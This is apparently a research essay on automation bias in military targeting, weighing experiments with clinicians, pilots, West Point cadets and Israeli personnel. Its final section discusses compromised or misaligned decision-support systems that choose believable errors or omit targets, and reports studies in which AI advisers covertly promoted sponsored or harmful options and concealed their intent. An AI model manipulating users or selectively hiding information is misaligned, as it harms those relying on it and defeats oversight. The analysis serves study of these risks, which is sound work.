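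It is also unclear how much of this deference is specific to machines. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that wrong advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy under either label. It also cites work in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. An officer might well have believed the same false report from a human analyst. But if no analyst would have made that report, the strike still counts as part of the system's reach.

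### Why a better system's mistakes can be harder to catch

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review for clinicians, reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, and that they also catch fewer when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. Reliability can have this effect even on someone who is rested and sensible.

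Suppose the artillery officer is right about 80 per cent of targets on her own. Each target either is a launcher or isn't, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the system depends on its accuracy:

| System's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which the system is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

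In the last row, the system is right and the officer wrong on 0.99 × 0.2 = 19.8 per cent of targets, while the reverse happens on 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8 per cent. If she cannot tell these two kinds of disagreement apart, she does best by always accepting the system's recommendation. She will then be right on 99 per cent of targets instead of 80 per cent, and she will accept all of the system's mistakes.

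The physicians faced a milder version of this choice. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, and CORA's was right in 171 of them. Always giving way to CORA would have raised the physicians' accuracy from 82.6 per cent to 87.5 per cent, but they would have accepted all 48 of the wrong answers where they had first been right, instead of 17.

Checking also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. If a proper check takes two minutes and one entry in ten is wrong, the officer will find a bad entry every 20 minutes of checking, on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, she will need more than 33 hours. Few people will keep up that effort on busy nights, and an officer who stops can point to a long record of good entries.

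A more accurate system can still be safer even if officers catch a smaller share of its errors. The share of entries that lead to a wrong strike is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that officers accept. Suppose a system is wrong on 10 per cent of entries and officers catch 90 per cent of the errors. One entry in 100 then leads to a wrong strike. If a new version is wrong on 2 per cent of entries but officers catch only 20 per cent of the errors, the figure rises to 1.6 in 100. If they catch 60 per cent, it falls to 0.8. A force that measures only the software's accuracy cannot tell whether wrong strikes have become more or less frequent.

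The medical experiments don't confirm the pattern directly. Dratsch and colleagues' system was wrong on 30 per cent of the test mammograms, far more often than CORA, yet readers seem to have followed it at least as readily. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust it, but the task and the form of the advice also differed from CORA's. A proper test would vary only the system's accuracy.

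### What changes a person's acceptance rate

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts only ten seconds for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned the same number of right answers with and without the countdown, 19 in 280. Time pressure still had effects that counting only right and wrong decisions would miss. The experts' estimates moved further towards the AI's, and when they went wrong, they missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points instead of 19.

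Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pressure in a clinic usually comes from a large number of cases rather than a clock on the screen. A targeting cell with hundreds of entries to review faces the same kind of pressure, which a ten-second countdown in an exercise may not reproduce well.

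Citations can make wrong advice harder to reject. When the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged that one of CORA's citations supported a wrong answer, their resistance to that answer fell from 92 to 35 per cent. Perceived support also raised the share of correct answers they adopted from 34 to 77 per cent. The physicians treated citations as evidence, as the designers intended, but could not reliably tell a source on the right subject from one that showed the answer was correct.

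The size of the drop is uncertain. It rests on 48 decisions, and the 95 per cent range for the 35 per cent figure runs from 17 to 53 per cent. More importantly, the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been more willing to say that the source supported it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that varies the answers and the citations separately.

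Related studies have found similar effects. Chanda and colleagues cite one in which radiologists deferred faster to both right and wrong diagnoses when they saw heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI system. In another, people said they trusted an answer more when it had citations, even when the researchers had picked the sources at random. Adding reasons to each queue entry, as the Brazilian design requires, could therefore lead people to accept more bad entries as well as more good ones. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output. That might help if the probabilities are accurate, but a wrong entry marked 94 per cent would probably be more convincing than one with no number.

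Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case a commander could not make people equally careful by ordering it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites other flight simulations in which responsibility for accuracy did reduce automation bias.

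The pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. An officer who tells an inquiry that she checked the drone feed before firing may therefore be sincere but wrong, which is one more reason to keep logs.

Warning people about the problem has had mixed results too. *Check the box!* describes a simulation in which participants did better after instructors told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. But Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered clinicians' accuracy even though they had been trained in AI. A short warning probably does more for someone who hadn't thought to check than for someone who finds the wrong answer convincing.

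The point at which people see the recommendation may be easier to control. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before they have formed a view, and that forming a view first can help them use the advice better. This may explain part of the difference between the medical studies, since Chanda and colleagues' physicians had already committed to an answer and Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had not. For the artillery officer, it would mean looking at each location before seeing what the system has identified there. She would catch more errors but lose much of the time the system was meant to save.

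### Experts on their own tasks

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who were not doing their own job. Ziadeh and Knoche examined 13 studies of AI systems that explain their output and found evidence of the bias in nine. All four studies that found little or none had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the studies that did find it, five used Mechanical Turk workers and two gave experts an unfamiliar task, such as labelling the topics of medical articles. Three used experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence was much weaker. (These groups add up to ten instead of nine, so the tally is approximate.)

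Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a large part of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no reason to check the advice properly. This is a serious objection to applying the results of student experiments to officers, and several of the medical results support it. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were not swayed by false alarms. Rosbach and colleagues describe their pathology experts as reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. They also found that reliance on the AI decreased with experience. Chanda and colleagues concluded that their physicians distinguished good advice from bad, though not perfectly.

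But some of these null results are weak. The aneurysm study had 30 readings by very experienced readers in each condition. Even if the readings were independent, the true change could have been up to about 24 points in either direction. Readings by the same few people are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

Experience does not always protect people from wrong advice. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, even though reading mammograms is ordinary work for them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding that experienced pilots missed more unannounced problems than inexperienced ones did. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which a computer aid for reading mammograms raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers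 who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. Prompts that missed a cancer could do the most harm to the best readers' results, and an average over all readers would have hidden that harm.

Experience seems to lower the acceptance of wrong advice in most of these studies, but the size of the effect varies too much to apply to another profession. The artillery officer has years of practice at the task, as the radiologists do, but unlike them she may never learn whether most of her past decisions were right, so her practice may have taught her less about when to overrule the queue. Only 12 of the 41 studies in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey tested the experts the system was designed for.

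## Do officers and soldiers accept wrong advice as often?

Few researchers have tested this on military samples. Most of them report less deference than in the civilian studies, and some also report more distrust of machines than of human analysts. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, has the most detailed test, which compares West Point cadets with the general public.

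### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each cadet did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five timed rounds, a cadet could see enough of the aircraft to be sure of the answer. The last five were harder, and some hid one feature completely.

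In each round, the cadet gave a first answer. In about one round in nine, the cadet then moved on without advice. In the other rounds, the cadet received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change that answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser and whether the advice was right.

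The civilians were 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The researchers picked them from a larger survey to resemble the cadets, and all were aged 25 or under with some university education.

To measure automation bias, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The study also estimates the rates for only the trials in which the AI was wrong, using a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent range 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

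### Which trials are in the denominator?

The study describes the lower pair of figures as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the counts suggest that they cover all the easier trials with AI advice. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or 519, and the study reports 516. The same calculation gives 1,580 for the civilians, and the study reports 1,592. Advice that is right at random half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, however good those answers are, so the AI should have contradicted the first answer in only about 260 of the cadets' trials and 790 of the civilians'.

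The modelled rates support this inference. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, the cadets made mistakes in 7.8 per cent of those trials (20 mistakes). The same assumption gives 18.0 per cent for the civilians (143 mistakes). Both figures are close to the modelled rates.

The totals could also cover the contradicted trials from all ten rounds, easy and hard, which would come to about the same number. But according to the study, the hard rounds were left out. This reading would also mean that the cadets' first answers were right at most 56 per cent of the time, although they had got 77 per cent right in practice.

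| Trials in the denominator | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 20 ÷ 516 = 3.9% | 143 ÷ 1,592 = 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong AI advice (assumed to be half) | 20 ÷ 258 = 8% | 143 ÷ 796 = 18% |
| Wrong AI advice after a right first answer (estimated from practice scores) | 20 ÷ 199 = 10% | 143 ÷ 414 = 35% |

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a right answer in 18 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. The second row shows that the civilians at the aircraft task did so equally often, and the cadets less than half as often.

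The last row assumes that people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, and it needs particular caution for the civilians. They got 52 per cent right in practice on a task with two possible answers, so many of them were probably guessing. It is reasonable to drop a guess when an apparently competent adviser disagrees, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from the cadets being better at recognising aircraft.

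The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The adjustment may also miss effects of skill that cancel out. A skilled observer starts with more right answers that bad advice could change, but she is probably less likely to change each one. Practice scores would then seem to make no difference, as they did here.

The denominator matters even more for the study's other main result, the rate of algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of correct AI advice. The study reports this in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. If the denominator includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, these figures probably count people who were already right and had nothing to change.

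The cadets would have received correct AI advice in about 258 trials, and they kept their first answer in 229 of these. Going by their practice scores, about 199 of the 258 first answers were already right. Of the other 59, the cadets corrected 29 and kept 30. On this estimate, they rejected correct advice about half the time when it could have helped them.

That estimate depends heavily on how many of their first answers were right. If 85 per cent were right, the share of useful advice they rejected falls to a quarter, and if 70 per cent were right, it rises to 62 per cent. Over the same range, the rate at which they gave up right answers for wrong advice stays between 9 and 11 per cent. The study's finding of low deference among cadets is therefore fairly reliable, but its finding that aversion is far more common than automation bias probably depends on people who agreed with the AI. Kahn,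 Horowitz and Resnick Samotin themselves warn that a person may keep a first answer because they are confident in it, rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

The published switching rates, which count every change of answer after advice from either source, are also inconsistent. They are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in the descriptive tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the text, with no explanation for the difference. In both pairs, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

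### What made the cadets different

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). Neither description had much effect on the civilians.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is generally sensible to believe a well-tested adviser more than an untested one, but in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others. The cadets believed what they were told about testing. If a headquarters wrongly told its officers that a target queue had passed its tests, they might accept more of its errors.

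The study suggests that military education explains the difference between the groups, but does not prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and West Point teaches them the basics of AI. But West Point also selects its students. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians, and 59 per cent of the cadets were studying science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director emailed.

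A person's background in AI had no detectable effect in the model, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for that background. If training does protect the cadets, it may do so through something other than knowledge of AI, such as practice at making decisions under pressure.

In a larger survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more deferential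 to AI, by teaching them just enough to become overconfident.

The upper end of the curve depends on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, and few respondents knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

Horowitz and Kahn justified using the general public partly by saying they had no reason to expect military personnel to differ on such a task. The cadets later differed by a factor of two, so an estimate for an artillery headquarters should not simply borrow a rate from a public survey.

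Paul Lushenko has used a conjoint experiment to study trust in AI within the US military. In such an experiment, respondents compare or rate descriptions of a system, and the researcher randomly varies the system's features to see which ones affect trust. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, this work and an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow show that respondents in some military samples trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

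Such attitudes are encouraging, but they may not predict how an officer will act after reviewing dozens of recommendations in one night. The artillery targeter in Katrina Manson's account was also sceptical of Maven before he found himself repeatedly clicking "accept".

### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

The largest military study so far suggests aversion to AI advice. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They used a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess target intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts.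 The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient.

Participants were instead more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, says the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike. The commenter also says that men, political conservatives and people with vengeful feelings towards the adversary approved more strikes.

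In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) uses these results to challenge a common assumption in the legal and ethical literature that commanders will defer to AI recommendations until human judgment is little more than a formality. He argues that scholars have repeated this so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although they rarely offer evidence from military decisions. He adds that they overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in a decision to strike.

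That criticism is fair. Much of the evidence that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations comes from civilian experiments and a few interviews, and anyone who claims that armed forces in general do so should have to explain the Israeli result. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations and asks for research on what makes reliance on AI rise or fall.

The experiment probably could not have detected the acceptance of wrong advice, though. It would have needed wrong recommendations that participants had some way to recognise as wrong. The abstract, the project description and Shereshevsky's summary mention none. They describe a comparison between two sources of information, which measures people's preference for one over the other.

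Suppose personnel approve 80 per cent of strikes when a human analyst proposes them and 70 per cent of the same strikes when an AI system does. By the study's standard, this is algorithm aversion. But if every target were a farmhouse mistaken for a command post, the same people would have accepted wrong advice from the AI system 70 per cent of the time. The finding of no automation bias therefore seems to mean that people did not defer to the AI system more than to a human, though they could still have deferred a great deal to both.

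Measuring indirect reach also requires a comparison with having no system. Without one, many headquarters would have no recommendation, because no analyst would have found the target. A third group that saw the raw intelligence but no recommendation from anyone would have provided this baseline.

It is also unclear whether the extra information closed the gap by leading participants to approve more of the AI's strikes or fewer of the human officers'. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation, which suggests that greater approval of the AI's strikes accounts for at least part of the change. If so, explanations increase a system's reach, but an experiment without wrong targets cannot show whether they do so equally for good and bad recommendations.

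An AI system can also have a large total effect even when officers are averse to its advice. In an argument he describes as theoretical, Shereshevsky suggests that analysts working by traditional methods might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Officers who distrusted the system enough to reject nine in ten of its targets would still approve 1,825 strikes a year, against at most 100 before. Shereshevsky worries that armed forces, which have never been obliged to attack every lawful target, would lose a restraint that came partly from being unable to find them all.

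### The Patriot batteries and the Vincennes

Two accidents show that military crews can both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification-friend-or-foe system, which is meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid started the chain of events, and the units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it.

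In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own wrong judgment.

The Patriot's error in 2003 would count towards its reach, since the aircraft would probably have survived without that error. (A Patriot battery can also run largely on automatic, so it is more than a decision-support system.) The Aegis identification did not have this effect on the Vincennes in 1988, and the crew would have done better to defer to it. Training that only taught crews to distrust their displays might have helped the Patriot crew, but it would have been useless or worse on the Vincennes.

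We can't estimate rates from either accident, because nobody counts the occasions on which crews followed correct data and no one died. Both crews, unlike the cadets in the West Point aircraft task, believed that something was coming to attack their own side, and both errors ended in a launch. Fear of an incoming attack may make people more likely to fire, whatever the machine shows. If it does, a crew will accept a false alarm more readily than a false all-clear, and a single acceptance rate for wrong advice would hide the difference. The West Point researchers randomised whether the advice was "friendly" or "enemy", so their data could show whether cadets treated the two differently, although the cadets themselves were not under threat.

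In the Patriot accidents, the crews were also following their units' normal practice, a kind of deference that no test of individuals will detect. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin similarly argue that if standard procedures require personnel to trust an AI algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies higher up in the organisation, and the operator may show no bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

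### Does training protect officers, or was the test too easy?

A defender of military training can point out that research with two armed forces, using different tasks and measures, did not find that participants simply rubber-stamped the AI's advice. The cadets had no command experience and only seconds to judge each aircraft, yet they switched to wrong answers less than half as often as civilians of the same age. Serving officers have more practice and would answer for a real mistake, which should make them more careful. In the Israeli experiments, participants distrusted the AI most when the most civilians would be harmed. Some of the field reports that suggest otherwise are also disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, argue that the early accounts of Lavender targets being approved within seconds were likely incorrect.

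The opposing case is that these experiments left out most of what makes people defer. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, nobody was ten hours into a shift, and a cadet who checked carefully did not fall behind on other work. In a war, commanders may want more targets than their staff can properly examine. A former senior US military official told Washington Technology, in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces are working through their prepared target list and start demanding new targets. The question then is how fast staff can generate them.

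The cadets also had little time to form a habit of following the advice. They saw it about nine times and got no feedback on whether it was right, and it contradicted them about half the time. Lyell and Coiera's review found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so random advice is a poor way to provoke deference.

The order of events was also favourable, because every cadet committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a target queue usually shows its suggestion first. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an AI highlighting one building on a screen full of structures while aircraft have minutes of fuel left. The West Point task had one aircraft and two possible answers, so the adviser could not narrow the choice. The experiment therefore could not measure omission errors, such as never looking at a building that the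 software left unmarked.

Finally, people may behave better than usual when they know researchers are watching. Another commenter on Schneier on Security raised this doubt about the Israeli study, noting that its results fit poorly with the reports from Gaza.

These two cases are compatible, because training could halve the rate at which officers accept wrong advice and months of fatigue and habit could then triple it. The West Point figure of 8 to 10 per cent is a reasonable estimate for an alert, trained person who has just formed her own view of a picture she can check. It is probably too low for an officer late in a night shift who sees the machine's answer first and can't easily verify it. No published experiment has measured military personnel in that position, so we don't know how much too low it is.

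An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying training and working conditions independently. The staff of a long exercise could randomly assign some officers to training in checking machine advice, then plant the same kinds of wrong recommendation in the first and tenth hours of a shift and in the first and last weeks of the exercise. If training protects people under pressure, the trained officers should keep their advantage at the end of a long shift. If the surveys have understated deference, trained officers should also accept more wrong recommendations as their hours and weeks of use increase, even if they start from a lower level.

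Random assignment matters because comparing cadets with civilians cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection. A simpler first step would be to give new cadets the West Point task in their first week and again two years later. If they resembled the older cadets on arrival, selection would be the better explanation.

A large enough exercise is feasible. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 8 to 16 per cent, each condition needs about 260 wrong recommendations if the trials are independent, which is roughly how many the cadets saw. Trials from the same officer are not independent, so a real exercise would need more. The system should be right most of the time, as a fielded one would be, and half the officers should see its recommendation before they form a view.

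Simulated combat would add some of the pressure that a survey lacks. The Australian Army Research Centre has published work on vision AI, software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen. In its research on ethical choices in battle, the Centre asks whether soldiers take less care when they can blame a technological aide for what goes wrong. Running the same shoot-or-don't-shoot scenes with and without the labels would directly measure the software's causal effect. The comparison could also cover omission errors, because vision AI classifies only objects in its digital library, and a soldier who relies on the labels may pay less attention to unlabelled objects.

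## Does evidence from honest mistakes apply to a compromised or misaligned system?

In the West Point experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random. In most of the medical and cockpit studies, researchers planted wrong answers to see how people would react, without trying to get any particular patient misdiagnosed. A compromised or misaligned system's outputs serve an intruder, or an objective other than its operators' own, so its errors may follow a pattern. If that pattern is related to how easily staff can spot the errors, an acceptance rate measured on honest mistakes will be wrong for that system.

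### Random errors and selected errors

Suppose the artillery officer accepts 5 per cent of the false entries that she can easily check, such as a launcher in an open field below her drone. She accepts 60 per cent of those that she can hardly check, such as a launcher inside a closed barn. Her overall rate depends on the mix:

| Share of errors that are hard to check | Share of all errors she accepts |
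|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 32.5% |
| 90% | 54.5% |

If the exercise staff seed errors at random and nine in ten are easy to check, they will report 10.5 per cent. That figure is correct for the exercise but about five times too low for a system whose errors are mostly hard to check, even though the officer is equally careful in both cases.

More generally, suppose officers accept a share *a*ᵢ of errors of type *i*, and that this type makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the errors in the test and *q*ᵢ of the system's actual errors. The test then understates acceptance by the sum of (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*a*ᵢ over all types. The gap is zero if the test has the same mix of errors as the system, or if officers accept every type equally often.

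An intruder gains nothing from a false entry that the officer rejects, so he will probably favour believable errors, and a random test will understate his influence. But he usually wants a particular result. If he wants the guns to hit a hospital that every map shows, the officer can easily check the error, and even 10.5 per cent may overstate the intruder's chances. Ordinary faults also tend to occur in hard cases, so a rate from a random mix is probably somewhat too low for them as well.

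It therefore helps to report a separate rate for each type of error. The highest of these rates, here 60 per cent, is an upper limit for any mix of the types tested. But random seeding measures that rate imprecisely when it yields few errors of that type. If 30 of 300 seeds are hard to check and the officer accepts 18 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 42 to 78 per cent. If she accepts none of the 300, the upper bound is 1 per cent for the whole mix but nearly 10 per cent for the hard errors. If she accepted none of 150 seeds of each type, the bound would be about 2 per cent for both.

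### What the queue leaves out

Suppose that one night all ten entries in the queue are real launchers, and the officer fires on eight of them. The system has made no false recommendation, so her wrong-advice acceptance rate can't be calculated. But the queue omitted an eleventh launcher, which shells her infantry until morning. Her staff would have found it if they had searched the footage themselves. A log of accepted and rejected entries would not show that the system changed what happened that night.

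Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this "triage trap" differs from automation bias because the commander never sees the missing targets and so cannot misjudge them. He wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses and alternative targets. That requirement would help with an overconfident system, but a compromised one would also be supplying the alternatives, so staff would need some from another source.

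Drinkall (2025) argues in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that tools for collecting and displaying battlefield data sharpen awareness, while tools that propose courses of action reshape the decision space. Omissions blur this distinction, because a map that leaves out a vehicle also removes the option of firing at it.

The nearest experimental evidence concerns omission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that the West Point design could not measure these. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one did.

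Trained experts make these errors too. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, analysed how five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, once without AI and three times with invented AI results. For four X-rays that showed lung cancer, the invented result was "normal". The radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan for 2.7 per cent of these cases without AI, and for 20.7 to 33.0 per cent with it, depending on how the results were displayed and whether the radiologists thought the hospital would keep those results on file. With only 20 readings of these four X-rays per session, the 95 per cent range for the highest figure is 21.5 to 46.9 per cent.

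Bernstein and colleagues also cite an earlier mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues. Readers without a computer aid recognised 46 per cent of the cancers that the aid missed, while readers with the aid recognised 21 per cent. In both studies the radiologists could see the whole image. The artillery officer can't see the places that her queue leaves out, so she may miss more than the radiologists did.

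*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* offers a way to count the cancers missed when an AI system rules out some mammograms before a radiologist reads them. The system would have ruled out 223 cancers. Radiologists in ordinary practice had missed 82 of these anyway, so the net loss was 141, or 0.17 per cent of the 85,220 mammograms ruled out. With fewer images to read, radiologists might also find some of the 66 cancers they had missed in the mammograms that the system would have left for them. If they found 10 to 70 per cent of those, the net loss would fall to between 134 and 95.

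A force could run its targeting system on old footage that analysts had already searched by hand, and count the launchers that the analysts found but the system did not show. This would measure ordinary omissions, but not those that occur only in conditions absent from the footage.

Ranking is a milder form of selection. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, little more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent chose one, not significantly more than with the search engine.

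Order alone therefore had little effect on people who could browse and knew their own taste. It probably affects an officer more if she has time to read only ten of forty entries, because she will never reach the thirtieth.

### Software that argues for its choices

When Salvi and his co-authors told the chatbot to actively promote the sponsored books, the share of people who chose one rose to 61.2 per cent, and only 22.3 per cent reported noticing any bias. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the share was 55.5 per cent, which was not significantly lower. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, fewer people reported noticing bias (14.6 per cent), but only 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book. Concealment thus reduced the effect of persuasion, compared with neutral listing, from 34 percentage points to 14.

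This is closer to a compromised system than a random error is, because the advice served a hidden aim unrelated to the quality of the books. But a sponsored book may still be good. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested harmful advice in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems with one good option and three harmful ones, and an AI adviser that either tried to help or had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option.

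In the financial problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the manipulative adviser and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one, a difference of 33 points. (The abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent, a difference of 26 points.) In the emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. Giving the adviser a set of established psychological tactics made little difference. Most people rated the manipulative adviser as helpful.

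In a much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

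| Who did the persuading | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had prepared and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

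The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

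### Would trained staff be as easy to persuade?

The persuasion results hardly apply to a target queue that shows only coordinates, a label and a confidence score, because such a display leaves little room for argument. They are more relevant to a system with a language model that staff can question about its recommendations. Even then, policy opinions have no correct answer to look up, whereas whether a lorry is a rocket launcher is a question of fact. The participants also had no duty to check what they read and could lose at most £1.

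Knowledge of the subject also gave some protection. In the policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This difference is small, and it doesn't show how much the AI would sway an experienced intelligence analyst. The shift in opinion from talking to the AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would do little to help an officer who must decide within minutes.

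A different experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. The AI in the Save the Children experiment had explicit instructions to raise donations, which may explain why the results differed. People may also be harder to persuade when more money is at stake, which would be reassuring for military decisions.

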